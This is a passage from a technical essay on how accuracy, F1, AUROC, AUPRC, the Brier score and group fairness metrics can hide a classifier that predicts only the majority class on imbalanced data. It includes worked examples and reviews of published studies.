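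Averages over repeated runs can also hide a collapse. If nine out of ten runs each have a precision of 0.264 and the tenth predicts no positives, its precision is undefined, and software that leaves out undefined values reports an average of 0.264.

Yardstick also treats the first class as positive by default, and for labels 0 and 1 that is the common class. M0 then has a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.985. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists this dependence on the choice of positive class as one of F1's faults.

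Precision is also unreliable when a model makes very few positive predictions. If M0 flagged only one person, its precision would be either 100% or 0%, depending on whether it was right. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that the MCC can also become unstable under extreme imbalance because it depends on a threshold.

### How many people should a model flag?

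Metrics that expose M0 can still disagree about which model is best. They disagree in the earlier population with three levels of risk, even though the scores there are perfect and only the number of flags changes.

| People flagged | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 97.0% | 0 | 0.500 |
| The 500 at 0.34 | 95.4% | 0.425 | 0.766 |
| The 500 at 0.34 and the 1,500 at 0.06 | 82.2% | 0.226 | 0.844 |
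| Everyone | 3.0% | 0.058 | 0.500 |

Accuracy is highest when the model flags nobody, F1 when it flags 500 people, and balanced accuracy when it flags 2,000. Each metric weights missed positives against false alarms differently. In balanced accuracy, for example, one missed positive counts as much as 32 false alarms at this prevalence.

The same disagreement appears on real tables. Liu and colleagues trained decision trees on their CLIMB benchmark tables, with and without randomly discarding negatives to even out the classes. On tables with an imbalance ratio below 5, discarding negatives raised average balanced accuracy from 0.721 to 0.733 but lowered macro F1 from 0.720 to 0.704. A model trained on balanced data flags more rows as positive, which would explain both changes. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could make the method look like a success or a failure, depending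 on the metric.

Van Calster and colleagues object to nearly all such metrics because they are improper, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can be expected to beat one with the correct probabilities. They exempt accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, and balanced accuracy and F1 at a threshold equal to the prevalence. The table above provides a counterexample for F1. At a threshold of 0.03, the perfect model flags 2,000 people and has an F1 of 0.226. A model that wrongly scored the middle group at 0.02 would flag only 500 people and have an F1 of 0.425.

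They recommend net benefit, which makes the exchange rate explicit:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of people,

where w is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of finding a positive. This ratio also fixes the cost-based threshold. M0 has a net benefit of zero whatever w is, so any model with a positive value is better than flagging nobody. With equal costs, w is 1 and net benefit is the same thing as lift, −0.031 for M1. If finding a positive is worth 20 false alarms, M1's net benefit is +0.015. The two models are level when a found positive is worth about 2.8 false alarms, which is simply 485 divided by 174. A useful model also has to beat flagging everyone, and at 20 to 1 that has a net benefit of −0.019.

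### Tabula-8B and the missing baselines

Published results often omit even the majority-class baseline. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model that predicts one column of a table from the others. Its developers had fine-tuned a general model, Llama 3-8B, on about four million tables written out as text. They reported that Tabula-8B beat XGBoost and TabPFN when all three had only a few labelled rows to learn from.

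Gorla and Puduppully tested a language model on 165 Kaggle tables, with four labelled rows in each prompt, and compared its accuracy on each table with that of always predicting the most common class.

| Type of task | Tables | Tables with no positive lift | Median lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | 30 | +2.5 points |
| Several classes | 55 | 30 | −0.3 points |
| Quartiles of a number | 46 | 5 | about +33 points |

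The model did no better than the baseline on 65 of the 165 tables. Most of its overall advantage came from the quartile tasks, which asked which quarter of the range a value fell into. The classes in these tasks are balanced by construction, so the baseline is only about 25%. Several of the tasks also asked for a stock's closing price, and these were easy because the training data contained test rows with their answers.

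The clearest collapse is on a table for predicting strokes, where Tabula-8B and the majority-class baseline were both 94.9% accurate and Tabula-8B's kappa was 0.000. Because its accuracy gain over the baseline and its kappa both round to zero, the model can have predicted a stroke for at most about six patients in 10,000, assuming all its answers were valid labels.

Zero or negative lift does not always mean that a model learned little beyond predicting the majority class, although Gorla and Puduppully interpret it that way. On a table of Uber trips, the model's accuracy was 84.5% against a baseline of 93.2%. A model that always predicted the majority class would have matched the baseline, so this one must often have predicted something else. Its kappa was 0.167, a little better than chance. On a table of space missions, lift was only 0.1 points but kappa was 0.242. M1 would also count as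 a failure by this standard, although it finds most of the positives. The 65 tables therefore include both majority-class solutions and models that raised too many false alarms.

One of the paper's headline figures shows how easily accuracy misleads without a baseline. The researchers fine-tuned the same Llama model on general instructions containing no tables. It averaged 58.6% accuracy on the 119 non-quartile tasks, which is 92.2% of Tabula-8B's 63.5%. But always predicting the majority class averages 57.0% on these tasks, or 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. The model fine-tuned without tables beat that baseline by an average of 1.6 points, only about a quarter of Tabula-8B's 6.5-point lift.

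Gorla and Puduppully also checked five other influential papers on language models for tables: a survey of the field and the papers that introduced TabLLM, UniPredict, GTL and CARTE. None reports a majority baseline or a metric that corrects for chance, such as kappa. The omission matters most for UniPredict, which reports only accuracy, averaged over 169 tables, and claims a 2.2% improvement over XGBoost. It matters less for TabLLM, whose main metric is AUC, because a model that has learned nothing has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the class balance.

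### Telling a constant score from a high threshold

Only metrics computed from the scores can show whether a model that flags nobody has learned anything. Ranking metrics depend only on the order of the scores. They include AUC (or AUROC) and average precision, the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Probability metrics depend on the scores' values. They include cross-entropy loss (or log loss) and the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label.

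A constant score of π has an AUROC of 0.5 and an average precision of π. Its Brier score is π(1 − π), and its log loss is the entropy of the labels, −π log(π) − (1 − π) log(1 − π).

The next table gives the values for a constant score and for two other sets of scores in the population with three levels of risk. At a threshold of 0.5, all three sets of scores label everyone negative, so each is 97% accurate.

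| Scores | AUROC | Average precision | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.0291 | 0.135 |
| True probabilities | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.0237 | 0.091 |
| True probabilities divided by 100 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.0299 | 0.203 |

When recall is zero, an AUROC of 0.5 points to a constant-score solution or to varying scores that contain no useful information, while an AUROC of 0.88 points to a below-threshold solution. The probability metrics then show whether the scores themselves are at fault. In the last row, these metrics are worse than for a constant score, although the ranking is good. Van Calster and colleagues use the same technique on an ovarian cancer model. Dividing its probabilities by 100 would leave AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, but doctors following its scores would advise even the highest-risk patients against advanced surgery.

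The Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even a constant score looks excellent when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, predicting 0.01 for every case gives a Brier score of 0.0099. (Van Calster and colleagues print 0.09, apparently a slip.) The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the model's Brier score by that of a constant π and subtracting the result from 1. It is 0 for the constant score in the table, 0.19 for the true probabilities and slightly negative for the last row. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend plotting the distribution of scores separately for positives and negatives, where a constant-score network would appear as two identical spikes.

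*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) follows the standard convention that a constant score has an average precision of π, but some ways of calculating the area under the precision-recall curve give a different value. A constant score produces only one real point on the curve, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.03. Software often adds an artificial starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. Joining the two with a straight line gives an area of 0.515, which makes a useless model look respectable. Davis and Goadrich (2006) pointed out in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that it is wrong to join points on this curve with straight lines. Some later papers still do so. For example, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses the trapezoid rule. The error is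 usually small when a model produces many distinct scores, but it is largest when every score is the same.

Some evaluation procedures hide the fact that a model scores every row below its default threshold. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a study of methods for imbalanced data, calculates F1 by flagging the highest-scoring rows, in a fixed share equal to the prevalence of the minority class. On a table of card payments, that is the top 0.17%. This compares rankings fairly, but it flags rows even for a model that would flag none at its default threshold.

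### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

The choice between AUROC and AUPRC hardly matters for detecting a majority-class solution, since both reveal a constant score and neither depends on the threshold, but it does matter for choosing between models that have learned something. Many researchers hold that AUROC is misleading when positives are rare and that AUPRC should replace it.

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view of an algorithm's performance" when one class is much larger than the other. Because there are so many negatives, a large increase in false positives may barely change the false positive rate. M1's false positive rate is only 5%, but about three-quarters of the people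 it flags are negative.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) used simulations to argue for the precision-recall curve. One simulated classifier finds half of the positives at a false positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, about 75% of the cases it flags are positive. If the number of negatives rises to 10,000, only about a quarter are, but the ROC curve stays the same. They also simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, and the one that ranked many more positives at the very top had a higher AUPRC.

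Saito and Rehmsmeier's example with real data is more persuasive because the best program depends on the metric. They ran five programs that search for microRNA genes on a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had the best AUPRC, 0.106, with an AUROC of 0.772. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of 0.008, so both programs did better than chance. A biologist who can afford to test only the top candidates would probably do better with MiRFinder.

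Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve hides nothing. Precision follows from recall, the false positive rate and the prevalence:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

They argue that AUROC describes the classifier, whereas AUPRC describes the classifier at one particular prevalence. In their simulations, average AUROC stayed the same when the share of positives fell from 50% to 1%, while AUPRC fell steeply. Subtracting the prevalence from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by the prevalence, did not make the values comparable across tables.

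This holds only if the extra negatives resemble the old ones. When Richardson and colleagues also added negatives that were very easy to recognise, AUROC rose but AUPRC did not change. The table applies both changes to the perfect scores for the three levels of risk.

| Negatives in the table | Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 9,700 | 3% | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 97,000, with the same mix of scores | 0.3% | 0.88 | 0.03 |
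| 97,000, with all the new ones scored below every positive | 0.3% | 0.99 | 0.24 |

Richardson and colleagues say that the rise in AUROC is correct because the task has become easier. But someone who investigates the 500 people with the highest scores still finds the same 170 positives. A bank could raise the AUROC of its fraud model just by including millions of payments that nobody would suspect.

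Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC for people who care mainly about the top of the ranking. It covers only false positive rates up to a limit, such as 10%. It separated the two kinds of classifier that Saito and Rehmsmeier had simulated, and it did not change with prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues reject this metric as well. They argue that a fixed limit has no basis in the costs of the errors, because the tolerable false positive rate depends on prevalence and recall.

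McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly where the two metrics differ. Pick a positive row at random and call its score t. Let FPR(t) be the share of negatives that score above t, and F(t) the share of all rows that do. Then, averaging over the positives,

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / F(t).

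Dividing by F(t) makes errors near the top of the ranking count for more. Suppose a model ranks a negative just above a positive, and a small improvement swaps them. In a table with 300 positives and 9,700 negatives, the swap adds the same amount to AUROC wherever it happens. A swap in the top two places adds about 0.0017 to average precision, but the gain is over 3,000 times smaller around rank 1,000, with 150 positives ranked that high.

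McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on how the model will be used rather than on imbalance. AUPRC suits a search for a few promising drug molecules, where each false lead is expensive. The microRNA example fits this advice because it is also a search for a few good candidates. AUROC suits cancer screening, where the worst errors are positives with low scores. It also suits comparisons of models with no particular use in mind. McDermott and colleagues add that it does not matter if AUROC looks too high, because a metric for comparing models only has to reward the right improvements.

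They also found that AUPRC can favour groups with a higher prevalence, because people in those groups tend to have the highest scores. When they simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC improved the ranking mostly within the 5% group. In one version, it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Experiments with XGBoost on four real tables gave mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences, and a mild effect in the expected direction where the prevalences differed more.

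The belief that AUPRC is superior spread with little support, according to their search of 1.5 million papers. Of the 424 papers they found making the claim, 167 gave no citation and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The most commonly cited source was Davis and Goadrich, who discuss the two curves but never say that the area under one should replace the area under the other. Recent work still repeats the claim. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same point.

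Sometimes the complaint about AUROC is about the threshold. *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia* uses AUPRC because AUROC can be fairly high despite poor recall when most cases are negative. The earlier example, with scores below the threshold, shows that this can happen, but AUPRC does not depend on the threshold either. Reporting recall at the threshold in use would address the problem directly.

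*Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (Flach and Kull, 2015) showed that AUPRC can also favour models with a lower expected F1, because it takes an arithmetic mean of precision where F1 uses a harmonic mean. Flach and Kull's alternative rescales both axes but has not been widely adopted. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, reports that the original code for this alternative went unmaintained for years and describes a further error in how that code calculates the area.

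*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* rejects both AUROC and AUPRC for applications that must limit the share of false alarms among flagged rows. AUROC relies on the false positive rate, and even a low rate can break such a limit when negatives are plentiful. AUPRC measures precision at given levels of recall, but an investigator who can tolerate, say, one false alarm in every two flags needs to know the highest recall available within that limit. The paper's own metric averages this recall over a range of limits.

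## What do fairness metrics report for a model that predicts one class?

Many fairness metrics give a perfect score to a model that flags nobody, because they compare groups and don't measure how well the model does in either. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* that fairness research often defines fairness as a metric having the same value for two groups. M0 labels everyone negative, so its recall is 0% in both group A and group B, which meets this definition.

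The table compares M0 with M1, which finds more than half of the positives. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Rate | M0, group A | M0, group B | M0 gap | M1, group A | M1, group B | M1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0 | 7.2% | 5.7% | 1.5 |
| Recall | 0% | 0% | 0 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Precision | 0/0 | 0/0 | undefined | 33.3% | 13.2% | 20.1 |
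| False omission rate | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.5 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.9 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 98.5% | 2.5 | 93.6% | 94.3% | 0.7 |

M0's demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds differences are all zero, while M1's are 1.5, 10 and 10 points. Anyone who chose between the two models on these metrics would pick M0, although M1 finds more positives in both groups.

M1 has the smaller gap on only two rows, accuracy and the false omission rate (the share of unflagged people who are positive). Neither gap is a reliable sign that a model flags nobody. Since M0 flags nobody, its false omission rate in each group equals the group's prevalence, and its accuracy is one minus that. Both of its gaps are therefore the difference between prevalences of 4% and 1.5%. If 3% of people were positive in each group, M0 would have no gap on any row where one can be computed, while M1 would still have an accuracy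 gap of 0.3 points.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, use a standard division of group metrics into three criteria:

- Independence: the predicted label does not depend on the group. Demographic parity is a metric of this kind.
- Separation: among people with the same true label, the predicted label does not depend on the group. Equal opportunity and equalized odds belong here.
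- Sufficiency: among people with the same predicted label, the true label does not depend on the group. Predictive parity belongs here.

M0 predicts the same label for every row, so its predictions cannot depend on any variable, and it satisfies independence and separation on every table. This is true whether its scores are constant or vary below the threshold, because these metrics use predicted labels rather than scores.

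Sufficiency is different. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, treat constant classifiers as a special case. They define predictive parity more strictly than usual, as equal precision and equal false omission rates, and point out that it cannot be stated for a model that flags nobody. Sufficiency can, because it concerns only the combinations of label and group that occur. With Y for the true label, R for the predicted label and A for the group, it requires

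P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r) whenever P(R = r, A = a) > 0.

M0 predicts only r = 0, so the right-hand side is the overall prevalence, 3%, and the left-hand side is each group's prevalence, 4% in group A and 1.5% in group B. M0 therefore violates sufficiency, and would satisfy it only if the groups had the same prevalence.

A useless classifier can also satisfy sufficiency. Benger and Ligett describe one that predicts which group a person belongs to. In the running example, it would flag all 6,000 people in group A and nobody in group B. Each prediction goes to only one group, so there is no second group to compare. The classifier therefore satisfies sufficiency exactly, even though its equal opportunity difference is 100 points.

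A model can also satisfy sufficiency while predicting only the majority class in one group. Suppose it flags 1,000 people in group A, including 165 positives, and nobody in group B. The 5,000 unflagged people in group A include 75 positives, or 1.5%, the same rate as among the unflagged people in group B. Yet recall is 69% in group A and zero in group B, so the equal opportunity difference is 69 percentage points. It would be zero if the model flagged nobody in either group.

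Benger and Ligett mainly study what happens when scores are thresholded. The resulting labels generally violate sufficiency, even when the scores equal the true probabilities in every group. A below-threshold network is an extreme case because its scores can be perfectly calibrated within each group while its labels are the same as M0's. A network that gives everyone a score of 0.03 is calibrated for the population as a whole but not for either group, so checking calibration by group would distinguish it from the below-threshold network here. The check would not distinguish a network that has learned only group membership, because one that gives everyone in group A a score of 0.04 and everyone in group B a score of 0.015 is calibrated in both groups.

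### What software returns for zero divided by zero

Some fairness metrics divide one group's rate by the other's instead of subtracting them. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, defines the demographic parity ratio as the smallest predicted-positive rate divided by the largest, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio is 0.79 for M1 and 0/0 for M0. Fairlearn stores its group results in tables from pandas, a data library in which 0/0 ordinarily gives a missing value.

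AIF360, another open-source library, has a function for the same kind of ratio. By default, it returns 0 with a warning for M0, which is the worst possible value for a ratio of two rates. The difference between the rates is also 0, which is the best possible value. A user can set the function to return 1 instead, and M0 then gets a perfect score on both metrics.

Precision has a similar problem. When a model flags nobody, an older release of AIF360 sets both precision and the false discovery rate (the share of flagged people who are negative) to 0, though the two add up to 1 for any model that flags someone. M0 therefore has a gap of zero between groups on both measures and seems to satisfy predictive parity, even though it has no flags that could be right or wrong.

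The same code has no such rule for recall, which becomes 0/0 when a group contains no positives. The test data cause this, so a good model has the same problem as M0. A random sample of 100 people from group B, where the prevalence is 1.5%, has no positives about 22% of the time.

The R package fairmodels leaves such values missing. When a user asked about missing values on GitHub, in *Fairmodels produce issue for output variable as protected variable*, someone replied that the cause was probably division by zero and that the package omits some results to avoid showing false information. This seems the best option, since reporting 0 or 1 would imply a result that M0 did not produce.

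The equal opportunity difference for M0 is 0, so readers have no undefined value to notice. According to AIF360's documentation, a difference of 0 "indicates equality of opportunity". Fairlearn's documentation more literally describes it as meaning that all groups have the same true positive rate (recall). Both descriptions are true of M0, but AIF360's is easier to misread.

A better safeguard is to print the rates next to the gaps. Fairlearn can list the smallest and largest group values of each metric beside the difference and the ratio. For M0, the largest predicted-positive rate would be 0%, making it clear that the model predicts no positives in any group.

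AIF360 also has "generalized" rates, which use scores instead of labels. The generalized true positive rate is the average score among positives, and the generalized false positive rate is the average score among negatives. Both are 0.03 for a constant-score network, while perfect scores in the earlier population with three levels of risk give 0.21 and 0.024. The rates themselves distinguish the two kinds of majority-class solution, but the gap in rates between groups does not, and it is again zero for a constant score.

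### A model that flags two people

Few trained networks flag exactly nobody. Suppose that a model flags two people, both in group A, and that one of them is positive.

| Metric | M0 | Model with two flags | M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0 | 0.03 points | 1.5 points |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 0.4 points | 10 points |
| Accuracy gap | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |
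| Demographic parity ratio | 0/0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Recall ratio | 0/0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The differences are still almost perfect, while the ratios have gone from undefined to the worst possible value. Neither describes the model well. The demographic parity ratio is mostly noise because it is so sensitive to one person. Moving one of the two flags to group B would raise it from 0 to 0.67, since the rates would then be 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 4,000.

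Precision is 50% in group A and undefined in group B. If AIF360's older code fills in the missing values with 0, group B's precision and false discovery rate are both 50 points lower than group A's. The lower precision looks like worse treatment of group B, but the lower false discovery rate looks like better treatment.

When a model flags almost nobody, the ratio between two groups' rates can fall well below 1, while the difference between them stays near 0. But a low ratio does not show that a model flags almost nobody, since a model with 60% recall in one group and none in the other also has a recall ratio of 0.

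### Perfect fairness when positives are few

A perfect score can also occur by chance when there are few positives. Brzezinski and colleagues studied this without training any models. They listed all 553,270,671 ways to fill in the confusion matrices for two groups totaling 56 people, then calculated six fairness metrics for each, treating every possibility as equally likely.

Perfect equal opportunity was more likely when there were few positives, and perfectly equal false positive rates were more likely when there were few negatives. The chances of a perfect demographic parity difference or accuracy gap stayed almost constant as the class balance changed. The relative sizes of the two groups had little effect on any of these chances.

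The reason is that recall can take few values when there are few positives. If each group has m positives, a model can find anything from 0 to m of them, which gives (m + 1)² combinations. Recall is equal in m + 1 of these, so under the researchers' assumption the chance of perfect equal opportunity is

(m + 1) / (m + 1)² = 1 / (m + 1).

If a model is equally likely to find any number of the positives in each group, independently of the other group, the chance that both groups have the same true positive rate falls as the number of positives grows. With one positive in each group, the chance is 50%, because the rates match when the model finds both or misses both. With 25 in each group, it is about 4%. In the running example, with 240 and 60 positives, it is 1 in 241.

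M0's score of zero does not depend on this coincidence, because its recall is always equal in both groups, however many positives there are. Real models are also much more likely to produce some confusion matrices than others, and training on imbalanced tables often pushes them towards the one where recall is zero in both groups. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong, and that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often perfect and undefined values occur.

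They recommend demographic parity and the accuracy gap as the most reliable metrics for imbalanced data, because their distributions change least with imbalance. These metrics do not help detect a majority-class solution, because M0 has perfect demographic parity on every table and a perfect accuracy gap whenever the groups have the same prevalence. They also found that perfect fairness can occur at any level of accuracy or of the G-mean (the square root of the product of recall and the share of negatives labelled correctly), which is zero for M0.

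Brzezinski and colleagues then trained six types of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from Adult, a table of incomes. They grouped people by sex, varied the share with high incomes (the positive class) from 1% to 99%, and kept equal numbers of men and women in each class. Each classifier used scikit-learn's default settings and ran 50 times at each share. The table gives the average recall for five of them. The paper's recall table omits the sixth, an MLP.

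| Classifier | 1% positive | 2% positive | 5% positive | 50% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3% | 2% | 18% | 83% |
| Decision tree | 30% | 24% | 34% | 77% |
| Naive Bayes | 86% | 91% | 33% | 34% |
| Logistic regression | 4% | 4% | 9% | 74% |
| k-nearest neighbours | not given | 2% | 7% | 79% |

At 1% and 2%, three of the five models were close to M0. At 1%, Naive Bayes instead flagged roughly 69% of the negatives as positive.

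The equal opportunity difference became unstable when positives were few, and the gaps in precision and in the accuracy of negative labels were even more unstable. Each test set held about 363 people, so when 1% were positive it had around two positive women and two positive men. A run in which the random forest found none of them got a perfect fairness score, even though the model was worse than in a run that found one woman and had a gap of 50 points.

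We cannot tell from the paper's AUC figures whether these classifiers had learned anything, because the researchers seem to have calculated AUC from the predicted labels instead of the scores. The random forest's AUC at 1% is 0.514, which is what its balanced accuracy would be with a recall of 3% and almost no false alarms. The other classifiers' AUCs match their balanced accuracy in the same way. The forest's scores may have ranked people much better than 0.514 suggests.

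### Near-perfect fairness on unemployment data

*Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025), a larger study, tested how 22 classifiers respond to wrong labels in 15 tables. It reports near-perfect fairness for two neural networks on one of these tables, ACS Unemployment, where a majority-class solution would be easy to miss. The table comes from a US census survey and has about 1.29 million training rows. Its reported imbalance ratio is 0.0353, so about 3.5% of people are positive (or 3.4% if the ratio compares positives with negatives).

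With clean labels, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer had equal opportunity differences of about zero between racial groups. MixUp and Label Group DRO, two methods designed for shifts in the data, had differences of up to 0.013, and logistic regression had differences of about 0.16. Accuracy was about 97%.

Always predicting the majority class would give about 96.5%, so the two transformers may have flagged hardly anyone. But this is far from proof, because "about 97%" covers very different models. Lift can be written as

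lift = π × recall − (1 − π) × false positive rate,

so recall is at least the lift divided by π. If accuracy were exactly 97.0%, the model would have to find at least 12% to 15% of the positives, depending on how one reads the imbalance ratio. If it were 96.5%, recall could be zero. A transformer with a recall of 15% in every group would have the same equal opportunity difference as M0.

A constant score is unlikely because, for each type of model, Jackson and colleagues reported fairness for the five trials with the highest AUC. A constant-score network has an AUC of 0.5, so it would reach the top five only if nearly every trial had failed. FT-Transformer's average AUC across the benchmark was 0.82. If the two transformers did label everyone negative, their scores probably varied but all fell below the decision threshold.

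The results with wrong labels are also compatible with this. Jackson and colleagues corrupted 30% of the training labels in one racial subgroup, mostly by changing negatives to positives. Accuracy stayed at about 97%, but the transformers no longer had near-perfect fairness, and their demographic parity differences reached as high as 0.144. Logistic regression reached an equal opportunity difference of about 0.79.

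A calculation suggests how a below-threshold network could produce such a change. Suppose that 30% of the negatives in the subgroup become positive and that no positives change. A person there with a true probability p then has a positive training label with probability

p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.7p,

which is above 0.5 once p exceeds 0.29. Elsewhere, p still has to exceed 0.5. A network that had flagged nobody could therefore begin to flag people in the subgroup and still flag nobody outside it. However, the wrong labels would also create a gap in a network that had previously found 15% of the positives in every group, so this does not settle the matter either.

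Recall or the predicted-positive rate would show whether the model predicts only one class, but the paper's discussion of this table gives only accuracy and fairness gaps. Jackson and colleagues say their complete results are in the project's GitHub repository, which is the place to look for either figure.

The missing rates also make other results hard to interpret. The paper reports that an MLP's predictive parity difference on this table rose by 700% with wrong labels, which could mean an increase from 0.01 to 0.08 or from 0.1 to 0.8. If the MLP flagged few people in each group, even a large percentage change may mean little.

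### Is a useless model fair?

M0 predicts the same class for everyone, but its errors affect a larger share of group A. It misses all 300 positives, of whom 240 are in group A (4% of that group) and 60 are in group B (1.5%).

Whether this is unfair depends first on what a positive prediction leads to. Jackson and colleagues describe equal opportunity as particularly relevant when a positive prediction brings a benefit, such as a job offer or medical treatment. Suppose the running example is a screening programme for a treatable disease, and a missed case does as much harm as 20 false alarms. The table gives the total harm per 1,000 people, measured in false alarms.

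| Model | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 800 | 300 | 500 |
| M1 | 368 | 199 | 169 |

M1 is better for both groups and leaves a smaller gap between them. M0 still scores better on the equal opportunity difference, because that metric measures only how equally the programme finds sick people in the two groups, and M0 finds none in either. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means removing a difference by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

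However, whether M1 is better than M0 for both groups depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. In group A, M1 finds 144 cases and produces 288 false alarms, or two per case found. In group B, it finds 30 cases and produces 197 false alarms, or 6.6 per case found. If a missed case is as bad as five false alarms, M1 is better than M0 for group A but slightly worse for group B, so someone in group B could reasonably prefer M0.

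The argument changes when a positive label brings a burden, such as a frozen bank account. M0 freezes no accounts, so no honest customer in either group suffers a wrongful freeze. The bank and the victims of fraud bear the cost of the missed positives, and the victims may not be in the table. Comparing recall between groups of account holders does not show which groups the victims belong to.

Here, M1's 10-point recall gap means that fraudsters in group B are more likely to escape detection than those in group A, which is hardly unfair to group B. Honest customers have more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is 5% in both groups, and they might also care about precision. About 87% of the people M1 flags in group B are honest, compared with 67% in group A, so an investigator who trusted every flag equally would be wrong more often about group B.

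A prediction of unemployment from the same table could lead to an offer of help with finding work or to the refusal of a loan. Because M0 never predicts unemployment, no one would be offered help in the first case or refused a loan in the second. The equal opportunity difference would be zero in both cases.

Some software builds this choice into the metric. AIF360 requires users to specify which label is "favorable" and calculates its rates for that label. If a bank switches the favorable label from "fraud" to "not fraud", the metrics change even though both models' predictions stay the same. M0 now gives everyone the favorable label, so its recall for that label is 100% in both groups. Its precision, previously undefined, is 96% in group A and 98.5% in group B. M1's equal opportunity difference falls from 10 points to zero because it now compares how often honest customers in each group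 get the right label. Its demographic parity ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.98.

*Group Fairness Metrics*, a course text, stresses that satisfying a fairness metric does not directly imply legal compliance. If a hospital used M0 to decide who gets treatment, an equal opportunity difference of zero would be accurate but would be a poor legal defence, because 240 people in one group and 60 in the other would have gone without care.

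## Can training for fairness cause the collapse?

A model that flags nobody has no gap between groups in recall or predicted-positive rate, so a training method that rewards small gaps can push a network towards flagging nobody. Whether this happens depends mostly on the loss that the method combines with the gap.

### The penalised objective

The simplest kind of fairness training minimises

loss + λ × fairness gap,

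where λ sets how much fairness counts. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, write a general version, a weighted sum of several performance losses and several fairness losses. A constant predictor makes the gap zero, so its objective is just its loss.

Suppose that the loss is the error rate. M0 has an error rate of π, and any other model has an error rate of π minus its lift. The other model therefore has a lower objective than M0 only if

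lift > λ × gap.

Lift can't exceed π, because no model is more than 100% accurate. When π = 3% and λ = 1, any model with a gap above 3 points is worse than M0, however accurate it is. In a balanced table with the same λ, the limit is 50 points.

M1's lift is −3.1 points, so M0 has the lower objective at every λ, including zero. If the loss weights errors by severity, the penalty can change which model has the lower objective. For example, if a missed positive is as bad as 20 false alarms, the average loss per person is 0.60 for M0 and 0.30 for M1. M1 then has the lower objective until λ reaches about 3 when the penalty is the equal opportunity difference, or about 20 when it is the demographic parity difference.

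The loss also determines how training closes a gap. M1 finds 60% of the positives in group A and 50% in group B. There are two ways to make these equal, assuming that precision in each group stays the same:

- Lowering group A to 50% means removing 72 flags, 24 of them correct. Accuracy rises, because 48 labels become right and 24 become wrong.
- Raising group B to 60% means finding 6 more positives and adding about 39 false alarms. Accuracy falls.

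An objective based on accuracy therefore favours levelling down. Removing the remaining flags while keeping recall equal raises accuracy further and ends at M0. If a missed positive is as bad as 20 false alarms, levelling down raises the weighted error total by 432, while levelling up lowers it by 81.

### Selecting a model by accuracy and fairness together

Researchers often train many models and plot their accuracy against a fairness gap to find the Pareto front, the models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on the other. M0 has higher accuracy than M1 and a smaller equal opportunity difference, so M1 is not on the front. M0 keeps any model with negative lift off the front in the same way. All four trained models in Dong and Quan's bank fraud comparison had negative lift, so adding M0 to such a plot would remove all of them from the front.

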